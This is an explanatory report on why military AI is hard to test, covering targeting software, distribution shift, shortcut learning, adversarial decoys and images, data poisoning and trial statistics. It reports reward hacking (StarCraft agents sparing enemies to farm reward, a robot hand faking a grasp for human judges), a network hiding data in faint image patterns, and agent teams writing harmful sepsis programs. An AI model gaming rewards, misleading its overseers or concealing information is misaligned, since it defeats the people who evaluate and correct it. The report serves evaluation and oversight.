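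The demonstration showed that the parts could work together at least once. Jacobs doesn't say how many attempts were made or mention any civilian vehicles, decoys or jamming. He also doesn't report whether the company gave the same order twice to see if the plan changed, which would be a cheap test to run without explosives. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the United States needs to experiment with such systems but warns that it is hard to verify that they behave reliably. The company expects the system to need at least another year of development before it can be deployed.

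### When many machines work together

A group can behave badly even when every member follows a simple rule. Suppose two drones are flying towards the same truck and neither is heading for a second truck nearby. Each follows the rule "if another drone is heading for your target, switch to the other one". Both detect the overlap at the same moment and switch to the second truck, then detect the overlap there and switch back, and they can repeat this until their batteries run out. A tester who examined only one drone would find nothing wrong. Numbering the drones and having only the higher-numbered one switch solves the problem, but someone has to notice the problem first. The number of pairs grows from 28 with eight drones to 1,225 with 50, so testers cannot rely on examining every interaction.

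Eight quadcopters flew as a group in a British trial in Wales, reported in May 2026. Two scouted ahead while the others tracked targets that stood in for an armoured column. A human operator gave permission to attack, and the group carried out a simulated bombing run. The Ukrainian news site izvestia.kiev.ua, summarising The Telegraph, adds that the developers built the swarm in four months and that the company Applied Intuition made over 200 test flights. That is a useful amount of testing if most flights involved the whole group and the final software, but the summary does not specify this. It also does not give the number of failures or make clear whether the operator approved each target or the attack as a whole. Unlike the formation flights by uncrewed jets, the trial did include finding targets and dividing up the work.

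Teams of language-model agents can fail for a different reason, which Srinivasan and colleagues studied on civilian tasks. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and even a perfect program that treated 27 of them and discharged everyone else would have cost $1,445 a patient.

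One study compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. With two less capable models, the gap was about 5 points or less. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results when working alone or on one team task are therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will do on a different task.

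On the sepsis task, a single agent scored 24 points better than a team across all five models. Much of this gap came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it when they did notice. After the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the gap fell to 4 points. The same behaviours appeared on the news task but explained its gap less well.

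Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to give one agent the job of meeting them, with the authority to change any part of the program. The size of the effect may be quite different in military software or with other companies' models. But Scout AI's system also splits a mission among several models, and the Air Force's framework could end up with a separate program for each of its 13 planning steps. Reviewers should ask which component or person checks the finished plan as a whole.

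### Speed and errors in the strikes on Iran

Staff in earlier conflicts spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets. The Maven platform reduced much of that work to several minutes before the American attack on Iran in February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). CSIS cites an assessment that, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

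The Pentagon and Palantir, which makes Maven, declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how well the platform had performed, and no public error rate exists. The faster process would have to be much more accurate than the old one to avoid doing more harm. If 1 strike in 100 hits the wrong target and the number of strikes rises tenfold, the error rate would have to fall to 1 in 1,000 to keep the number of mistakes the same.

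The best-documented error is the attack on a school in Minab on the first day of the war, when two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite images showing that a wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a military facility. Staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day.

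In March, officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation later told the Los Angeles Times that old intelligence, haste, staff cuts and too much reliance on Maven all contributed. The original mistake predated the software's role in the attack, and a better image detector would not necessarily have corrected it, because the building did exist. The process lacked a check on whether the building's recorded use was still correct.

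Some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. As with the teams of agents, each part of the process could do its job without anyone making sure that the result was safe.

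Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already found some. Software could therefore plausibly have raised a warning about Minab, if it had had access to the analyst's note or recent images. But these few finds do not show how many errors the function misses.

The Pentagon's report could answer some of these questions. Officials described it as nearly complete for several months, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October 2026 that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the elections. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing,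 so a fixed date would be a stronger requirement.

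## How learned systems fail when conditions change

The database entry that listed the school in Minab as a military site was out of date. A trained network can also go out of date, because its connection strengths depend on the pictures or practice its developers had at the time. Conditions may change by chance, as when it snows, or an enemy may change them on purpose. Other systems learned the wrong thing from the start, and nobody finds out until the systems are used in conditions where what they learned no longer works.

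### New places and new weather

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a system's training data and the conditions in which it is used. Training reduces the average error, and errors in a rare condition add little to that average. Suppose 95 per cent of the training pictures show dry ground, where the network misidentifies 2 per cent of vehicles, and 5 per cent show snow, where it misidentifies 30 per cent. The average error is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.4 per cent. In a winter campaign with snow in 90 per cent of the pictures, it rises to 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 30 = 27.2 per cent, although the network has not changed. Testers should therefore ask for separate results for each kind of terrain, weather and sensor.

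In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 detectors to find landmines lying on the ground, using pictures from Italy. They then tested them on pictures from the United States, where the slopes, camera angles and distances also differed, and all 35 did worse than in Italy. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding mines without false alarms, the score of the best detector in Italy fell from 0.908 to 0.470. The score of the best detector in the United States fell only from 0.880 to 0.799. A buyer who relied on the Italian results would have chosen the wrong detector for the United States, although the one that did best there was about 18 times slower and might not suit a small drone's computer.

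When conditions changed, many of the detectors missed more mines without raising many more false alarms. For one detector, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 91 to 98 per cent, while the share of mines it found fell from 76 to 36 per cent. An operator who saw almost no false alarms could easily have concluded that it was working well. A lack of alerts may therefore be the sign of a distribution shift, so testers need to put known objects in the new area and count how many the detector finds.

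They should also check that the test labels are correct. In an earlier version of this picture collection, the labels for the two types of mine were swapped in the American pictures, which caused much of the apparent failure to cope with a new country. Correcting the swap raised the average score of one family of detectors by about 25 percentage points without any change to the detectors.

### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

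Training strengthens whatever connections reduce the error, including ones that lead the system to recognise a tank by the mud in one field. Researchers call this a shortcut, and it stops working when the tank moves to different ground.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, looked for shortcuts in MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used as a benchmark for more than 25 years. A modern network identified the vehicle correctly in 99.1 per cent of the test images. Shaya then trained the same kind of network on images with the vehicle blanked out, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. This network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

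This result shows that a network can identify the vehicles from the ground around them, but not that the ordinary network relied on the ground. An earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, provides better evidence of that reliance. When they blanked out the ground in images given to an already trained classifier, its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent. When they blanked out the vehicle instead, accuracy fell to 27 per cent. Some of the drop may have come from the blanking itself, since the classifier had not been trained on images with no ground.

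Using a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types, Shaya trained a network on two simple kinds of scene and tested it in towns, factories and woodland. Accuracy fell from 96.8 to 22.8 per cent. Showing the network only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8 per cent, so the background had caused some of the errors. But most of the loss remained, so shortcuts such as relying on the background explain only part of the failure.

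More training data did not stop a network from using the background to identify vehicles. A network first trained on about 180,000 other radar images scored 99.1 per cent on MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles. This matched the score of a network without the earlier training, but the first network was even better at identifying vehicles from the ground alone. A good score on images with the target removed suggests that a network may be relying on such a shortcut, and a developer can check for this with one extra training run. A tester who cannot retrain the network can test it on new images of the same vehicles on different ground.

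### Rewards with loopholes

A policy trained by reinforcement learning can similarly earn reward without doing its job. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI. In one, researchers trained agents to fight battles in the computer game StarCraft II and rewarded them for damaging an enemy's health or shields. Some enemies can regrow their shields. If such an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shields, killing it at once earns a reward of 150, but letting its shields regrow twice before killing it earns 250. The agents learned to spare these enemies when they could have killed them, wait for the shields to recover, and attack again. When the researchers closed this loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

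A developer who watched only the reward would have seen excellent progress. The warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while the real measure of success, such as fights won, does not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recording the two separately. A reviewer can ask to see both, because the reward alone cannot reveal the problem.

Human judges alone do not solve the problem. In another project, people watched video of a robot hand and decided whether it was grasping an object. The software learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to grasp it. An officer who judges a drone's attack from the drone's own video has a similarly limited view.

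Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, studied 15,247 training episodes and tried several countermeasures. At best, these reduced reward exploitation by 54.6 per cent under controlled conditions, and they found this reduction harder to achieve in practice. Testers should therefore expect some loopholes to remain, possibly in the simulator itself, as with the scoring of head-on shots in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

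### Why a network can be confidently wrong

Many networks first give each label a raw score, z, and then turn the raw scores into percentages. For a network with three labels, the formula is:

confidence in "tank" = e^z(tank) ÷ (e^z(tank) + e^z(lorry) + e^z(car))

A clear picture of a tank might get raw scores of 6 for "tank", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "car", which gives 98 per cent for "tank". A picture of a combine harvester, which resembles none of the three, might get 2, −2 and −3. That also gives 98 per cent for "tank", because the formula for the percentages uses only the differences between the scores. The percentages for the network's labels must add up to 100, so nothing is left for "none of these". Developers can add a label for other objects, but they cannot collect pictures of every object a drone might encounter.

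ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that neither operators nor current systems can reliably notice such errors as they happen. A recent test of warning software supports this for single images. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), Almansour and Tonguz trained networks to recognise types of place in aerial photographs, then tested them on photographs from a different collection. One network's accuracy fell from 98 to 84 per cent. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar photograph, the six detection methods they tried on this network picked out the unfamiliar one only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When set to get 95 per cent of one group right, the methods misjudged 83 to 88 per cent of the other, so an alarm based on them would either go off for most familiar photographs or miss most unfamiliar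 ones.

Comparing a batch of 16, 32 or 64 photographs with the training data worked better. One method was reliable with 16, while others needed more. But a drone needs time to collect a batch, and the published processing times don't include this. Consecutive video frames also contain much less information than the same number of separate photographs. A batch alarm can't identify which picture the network got wrong, and the network still got most of them right in this test.

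Some unfamiliar conditions are much easier to detect because the aircraft already records them. Shaya found that accuracy fell as the gap widened between the radar's downward viewing angle and the nearest angle in the training data, averaging 57 per cent at 15 degrees, 39 per cent at 30 and 26 per cent at 45. A few lines of code could send any image with a large gap to an analyst. The same approach could work for altitude, season and region, but not for a new kind of camouflage, which no instrument records.

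### When an enemy causes the change

A decoy copies the features a network uses to recognise a target, and camouflage hides them. CSIS reports that both armies in Ukraine confuse both algorithms and human operators with inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and advanced camouflage. In large numbers, decoys can work even when a detector rejects most of them. If a detector flags 90 per cent of real tanks and only 10 per cent of decoys, an enemy who sets out nine decoys for every tank can make half of its alerts false.

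An enemy may not need a decoy if the detector has learned to rely on the ground around a vehicle. Shaya cites a study by Geng and colleagues in which swapping the ground behind the MSTAR vehicles cut accuracy to between 50 and 60 per cent. The researchers edited images rather than moving real vehicles, but the result suggests that parking somewhere else could help an enemy.

Altered images exploit patterns that people do not notice. Someone with access to the network can use much the same calculation as in training to find changes to the picture that increase the error. If each of 10,000 pixels shifts a raw score by 0.001 in the same direction, the total shift is 10, more than enough to change the label in the tank example. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.1. A detector that copes well with random noise may therefore still be easy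 to fool on purpose.

Dharna and colleagues describe a network that used such invisible patterns without anyone attacking it. It had to turn aerial photographs into maps and the maps back into photographs. One photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The roof looked plain grey on the map, but the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph because the network had encoded them in faint variations of the grey. On a battlefield, the enemy usually has to alter the object rather than the image file, so the pattern must survive changes in distance, angle and light, which makes such an attack harder but not impossible.

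Corrupted training data harms a weapon before it is fielded. The landmine pictures give some idea of how much bad labels matter. Some of the original labels were missing, false or misplaced, and five detectors trained on them averaged 60.4 out of 100 on a corrected test. The same five designs averaged 87.5 when trained on corrected labels. These errors were accidental, and a saboteur could be more selective, for instance by mislabelling only one type of vehicle so that the overall score hardly changed. CSIS notes that Ukrainian companies can collect training data from social media, where anyone, including the enemy, can post pictures.

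Testers can look for deception by comparing different kinds of evidence. An inflatable tank may look real on an ordinary camera but show no engine heat on a thermal one, unless the enemy has added a heater. To check for corrupted data, testers can have independent people relabel a sample. Exercises also need a team that tries to fool the detector, since much worse results with that team than without it are the clearest sign that the detector can be deceived.

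CSIS also says that AI can see through decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. This can be true even though CSIS reports that decoys confuse algorithms, because a network may recognise last month's decoys and fail on this month's. CSIS gives no measured rates for either finding. Its conclusion that models need constant updating with new battlefield data is better supported, because it follows from how training works and Ukrainian companies have acted on it by building small models that they can retrain quickly. A reviewer told that a detector defeats decoys should ask for the date of the newest decoy in the test.

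### What self-driving cars have shown

Armed forces publish little about their failures, but self-driving car companies in the United States have to report crashes. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Missy Cummings (2026), the critic of the AlphaDogfight match, uses these reports to draw lessons for weapons. She sorts the crashes in California in 2023 into four groups.

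| What went wrong | Share of crashes | Anticipated in development? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection, with another driver hitting the braking car from behind | 50% | No |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | No |
| Missed detection | 10% | Yes |
| Planning mistake | 7% | Yes |

Some of the crashes in the first row may have had ordinary causes, since human drivers are also hit from behind in about 30 per cent of their crashes. But the two largest groups were discovered only once the cars were on public roads. In one accident, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving Cruise car, which hit her. The Cruise car had detected her before the collision but not once she was underneath it, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it moved to the kerb. Cummings concludes that countries need physical test ranges, because a weapon tested only in simulation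 may have faults that nobody has thought to simulate.

Waymo calculates that, over 270 million miles up to June 2026, its driverless taxis had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or roughly 185 instead of 1,026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied about 50 million earlier miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the taxis in that study had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin.

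On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three cars had driven into a construction zone and another had tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. It says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

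Waymo already knew about the fault. It had paused freeway rides in May because of problems in construction zones, recalled its cars in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to software that put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. California's regulator says the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action.

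The injury record can be accurate and the ban still justified. On its safety page, Waymo has compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets, so the record is weak evidence of how safe they are on freeways. An average over millions of ordinary miles can also be excellent even if the cars repeatedly mishandle one uncommon situation. Anyone assessing a weapon should be just as careful with a good overall hit rate.

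Cummings argues that nobody can claim AI drives better than people, because every self-driving car company relies on remote staff to help its cars. The cars' injury record is still good evidence about how safely the cars and staff operate together. It is weaker evidence about a drone whose link is jammed, because the drone could not get help from remote staff.

Another reason crash rates do not carry over to war is that an enemy can cause failures deliberately. On the road, workers put out cones and signs so that drivers will notice them, and most other drivers try to avoid a collision. A failure that occurs in one situation in a million stays rare there, but an enemy who discovers that situation can create it repeatedly. Waymo could also suspend freeway rides while it worked on the problem, whereas an army in battle may have no replacement for a failing weapon. The difficulty of fixing a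 known fault does carry over, and it can only be greater when an enemy is trying to bring the fault back.

### What retraining costs

Retraining on new data often restores accuracy. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), Fang, Jeon and colleagues, including co-authors from the US Army's research laboratory, adapted vehicle detectors to unfamiliar areas. The adapted detectors scored 4 to 23 per cent better there than detectors trained only on the original area.

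Retraining a network changes its connection strengths, so the earlier tests were tests of a different network. Suppose the old and new versions each get 950 out of 1,000 test pictures right. The new version may get a different 50 wrong, including ambulances that the old one always recognised. Testers should therefore compare the two versions picture by picture. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeated tuning for one region can make a weapon perform worse in others, even those included in its training.

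Shaya's experiments showed that an incomplete update can do harm. A network trained to recognise 40 types of vehicle from one radar angle was only 22.4 per cent accurate from an angle 45 degrees away. When the training data also included images of 30 of the types from the new angle, accuracy was 68.6 per cent on those types but only 9.0 per cent on the other ten. The network mistook most images of those ten for one of the 30, apparently because it had learned to associate the new angle with them. If an army updated a detector with many new pictures of tanks in snow but few of civilian cars in snow, the detector could likewise learn to associate snow with tanks and mistake cars in snow for them.

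After an update, earlier tests of the airframe, the sensors and any unchanged hand-written code still apply, and a computer can run the new version on all the old test pictures overnight. Flight tests take much longer to repeat, but a developer's assurance that an update works cannot replace them. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Waymo told the Austin school district it had fixed the problem of its cars passing stopped school buses. The district then recorded at least five more violations.

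The more often a detector is updated, the less time there is to test each version. A commander may have to choose between a detector with a month of test results, none of them involving the enemy's latest decoys, and one that was trained on those decoys yesterday but has never been flown. Testing the updated detector on the old images and a few hundred new ones, including many of civilian vehicles, would at least show whether the update had made it much worse at something it used to do well.

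## How many trials it takes to predict performance

Every flight trial takes a real drone and time on a test range, so developers usually run only a few. In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1, the government's hub for new defence technology, tested drone guidance systems from seven companies and gave each company no more than three attempts. Six of the seven passed. The ministry calls this the first large-scale test of automatic guidance with a single scenario and clear criteria, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*.

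Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Companies that did this twice earned a recommendation for procurement.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a system hits with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It can pass with two hits and a miss, in any of three orders, or with three hits:

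chance of passing = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

| True hit rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 90% | 97% |

The test weeds out most systems that hardly work, but a system that hits half the time passes half the time. If half the systems on the market hit 90 per cent of the time and the other half hit 50 per cent, about a third of those that passed would be systems that hit only 50 per cent of the time.

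A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of hit rates that fit a result reasonably well. For two hits in three trials, that range is about 9 to 99 per cent. The lower end is the hit rate at which two or more hits would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time (3p² − 2p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.09). The upper end is the rate at which two or fewer hits would be equally rare (1 − p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.99). Three hits in three would raise the lower end only to 29 per cent.

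The trial is more informative about the seven companies as a group. Six passes and one failure imply 12 to 19 hits in at most 21 attempts, an overall hit rate of roughly 57 to 90 per cent. This range includes the 70 to 80 per cent that CSIS estimated for drones with autonomous navigation. A buyer can reasonably conclude that this kind of guidance usually works in this scenario, but cannot tell which company's product is best.

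A longer test would separate the products much better. If each company flew 20 attempts and needed 14 hits, a system with a 50 per cent hit rate would pass 6 per cent of the time, while one with an 80 per cent hit rate would pass 91 per cent, about as often as it does now. Seven companies would need 140 drones, which is very few for a country that expects to build millions this year. The ministry says it wants to buy the most effective systems as quickly as possible, and the delay from 17 more flights per company seems small if it helps identify those systems more reliably.

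### Ruling out rare failures

Lockheed Martin reported 27 AI-controlled intercepts by the X-62A over eight flights, but not the number of attempts. A company vice president said the flights showed that the AI works "effectively and reliably". Even if every attempt succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If the failure rate is f, the chance of 27 successes in a row is (1 − f)²⁷, which falls to 5 per cent when f is about 0.10. If there were also three failed attempts, this upper limit would rise to about 24 per cent.

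The same calculation gives the number of trials needed to rule out any failure rate. With no failures it is roughly 3 ÷ f.

| To show that the failure rate is below | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

A wrong-hit rate of 1 in 1,000 is not an overly strict standard for a weapon in mass use. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, so at that rate about ten would have hit the wrong object. But at the X-62A's pace, 3,000 intercepts would take almost 900 flights.

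The software would also have to stay the same throughout the trials. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect", in which fixing one problem creates others. When researchers trained autonomous vehicles on crash data, for instance, the vehicles learned evasive manoeuvres so aggressive that they caused more crashes.

### Why real trials count for less

All these figures assume independent trials. The X-62A's intercepts came in groups of three or four per flight, and the weather and sensor settings were probably the same throughout each flight. In the extreme case, all the intercepts on a flight would succeed or fail together. The 27 intercepts would then count as only eight trials, and even a perfect record would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 31 per cent. The real upper limit on the failure rate is between 10 and 31 per cent, and only flight-by-flight results could narrow that range.

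Test conditions are also usually easier than those in war. The ministry's scenario had one kind of target, and its description mentions no jamming, decoys or civilian traffic. *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a separate trial in which drones from eight manufacturers flew under jamming, and only some completed the full set of tests. Those were different drones, so the results are not comparable, but they show why a buyer should ask about jamming. If there were no civilian cars on the range in September, that trial provides no evidence about how often the drones would wrongly attack one.

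The number of possible conditions is a harder problem because each new factor multiplies it. Suppose a drone might encounter four kinds of ground, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and three kinds of camouflage, each with or without jamming. That makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 288 combinations. Flying 29 trials in each, enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10, would take 8,352 flights. Adding five types of vehicle raises this to 41,760.

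The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that an autonomous system could easily encounter billions to trillions of combinations of conditions. Just 30 yes-or-no conditions produce more than a billion combinations, and 40 produce more than a trillion.

Testers can partly get around this by choosing 16 of the 288 combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as snow with jamming, occurs at least once. This form of combinatorial testing will often expose a fault that two conditions cause together. It may miss a fault that requires three, and 16 flights are far too few to measure a failure rate.

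Testers can estimate an average failure rate without covering every combination of conditions. If they draw conditions at random in the proportions expected in war, 3,000 trials without failure are enough to show that the average rate is below 1 in 1,000, however many combinations exist. But they have to guess those proportions, and an enemy can change them. Suppose there are 288 combinations, and a drone always fails in one and never in the others. If all are equally common, 29 random trials will miss the fault nine times out of ten, and an enemy could then make that combination common.

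### Simulation, searches, field records and proof

Testers can run thousands of simulated trials, but the resulting failure rate is only as accurate as the simulator. Directly confirming a predicted failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take thousands of real flights, which simulation was meant to make unnecessary. Testers can check the simulator with fewer flights in conditions where failures are common. If it predicts that 40 per cent of flights will fail in strong gusts, 30 real flights in strong gusts will show whether that prediction is badly wrong.

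The causes of failures can be more informative than their number. The Delft racing drone had a 90 per cent success rate in simulation and completed five of its seven real flights. A drone with a true success rate of 90 per cent would complete five or fewer of seven flights about 15 per cent of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the simulator was inaccurate. The camera errors behind some of the crashes are much stronger evidence.

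Testers can also use a program to search for failures. It runs a simulated attack, measures how close the attack came to going wrong, changes the conditions to make failure more likely, and tries again. This finds faults much faster than random trials, but the share of runs that fail is no longer a failure rate, because the program favors conditions that cause failures. Testers can correct for this if they know how common those conditions are. Suppose a drone fails in 40 of 100 runs with low sun on a wet road, and 1 mission in 500 meets those conditions. This fault adds 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.0008 to the overall failure rate, or 8 failures in 10,000 missions. Measuring it equally well with random trials would take tens of thousands of runs. However, the search can vary only the conditions its developers thought to include, so a search that finds no faults is weak evidence that the system has none.

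Combat records may number in the thousands and include conditions that nobody thought of, but they can be missing outcomes. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones and learns what happened to 700, of which seven hit the wrong object. The error rate is 1 per cent among the known cases, but the true figure could be anything from 0.7 to 30.7 per cent, depending on the other 300. Terminal guidance makes this worse because it often takes over just when the crew has lost the video. Crews also choose when to launch, so a good record may partly reflect their judgement about when the software works.

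Mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tried. Take a toy network that looks at two pixels, a and b, and computes a score:

score = 3 × max(0, a − b) − 0.5

The model labels a picture "tank" if its score is above zero. In one picture, pixel a is 0.6 and pixel b is 0.2, which gives a score of 0.7. If haze or an enemy can shift each pixel by up to 0.1, a − b must lie between 0.2 and 0.6, and the score between 0.1 and 1.3. The score is always above zero, so no such shift can change the label. This single calculation covers infinitely many pictures, with certainty rather than 95 per cent confidence.

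A real network has many units like this one. Each is either at zero or above it, and an exact proof may have to examine both possibilities for every unit whose state isn't already known. Fifty such units can produce over a million billion combinations. Faster methods track only the range of each value, as in the example, but the ranges tend to widen with each layer until they no longer rule out a mistake, even if the network would never make one.

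Engineers must also state in mathematical terms what they want to prove. "No pixel changes by more than 0.1" is easy to write down, but nobody has a formula for every possible picture of an ambulance. A proof can therefore show that small changes to one picture won't change its label, without showing that the label is right or that the next ambulance will look similar. Proof is more useful for a network whose inputs are a few measurements, such as height and speed, because engineers can state the safe limits exactly. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends formal verification, its term for such proofs, for problems including safety and test coverage, but does not list it among the remedies for black-box components, such as neural networks.

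### American guidance and the staff to apply it

According to the same guidebook, no single method provides enough evidence. It advises testers to start with small experiments and to combine simulation, formal analysis and live tests into one argument for the system's safety and effectiveness. The guidebook is advisory and does not claim that its methods are sufficient.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets binding procedures for operational testing, which examines whether a system works in realistic use. Testers must have a dataset that shares nothing with the training data, that the developers never see, and that includes unfamiliar examples. This is a good safeguard against a network that has learned shortcuts. But the manual concentrates on supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and expressly excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until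 test procedures for them mature. As issued, it covers a tank detector but not a policy like the one that won the AlphaDogfight Trials or a language model that drafts plans.

Even these rules need people to apply them, and in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the armed services' tests and gives Congress an independent opinion. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, records 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 just after it and 45 in January 2026. Other accounts put the starting number as high as 126. The office also cut the list of programmes it oversees from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, but the number of programmes per post still rose from about three to almost four.

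Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Former officials told Defense One, for *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), that the staff cut might make the office's second opinions worse without affecting safety, because the military services still run the tests. But staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

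Fast-track programmes are the largest gap. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such programmes in February 2026. Software can move even faster. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) notes that the Pentagon's January strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release. It also reports that the department relies on its suppliers' own test results and has missed the deadlines for setting up a test environment and an evaluation team that Congress authorised. Testers could run a language model on 3,000 recorded problems in 30 days if the problems and correct answers had already been collected.

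Outsiders can now check less of this themselves because the Pentagon's testing office has removed its public reports from its website, including material that had been available for years. An official quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That risk is plausible, but it does not explain why the office could not publish the number of trials and failures for systems where those figures reveal little.

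As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its test policies by the end of the year, according to GAO.

### Are the tools for prediction missing?

In *Artificial Intelligence and War* (June 2025), Carol Kuntz of CSIS argues that the Pentagon has a deeper problem than staffing, because it lacks analytical tools to predict how accurate an algorithm will be and does not seem to be developing them. She distinguishes a soldier's decision from a commander's. The soldier has to know whether an algorithm will pick out enemy tanks, and only enemy tanks, in a particular battle on a particular day. The commander, who is planning an operation, has to know whether an algorithm that worked before will work on a future battlefield whose details are still unclear. A good test record helps much more with the soldier's decision than with the commander's.

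Kuntz acknowledges that individual programmes sometimes have excellent measurements, but she sees no sign of shared measurements that would let commanders compare programmes or predict performance. She suggests borrowing companies' methods for measuring how much new data differ from the training data, and having selected military commands compete with the Pentagon's AI office to build better tools. Until such tools exist, she would keep AI out of networks that identify targets and assign weapons to them. She would accept lower standards for software that only picks out images for analysts who can review them without severe time pressure.

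Her diagnosis rests on public information, so classified work may have gone further. The September 2025 guidebook, published after her report, answers part of it with a long list of test methods. But it warns that black-box components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios", which is very close to her complaint. It is also unclear how far better tools could solve the commander's problem. Testers can collect pictures with more and less snow, so the tools could estimate how much accuracy falls as snow cover increases, but not how much it would fall against camouflage the enemy has yet to invent.

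### Testing cheap weapons in use

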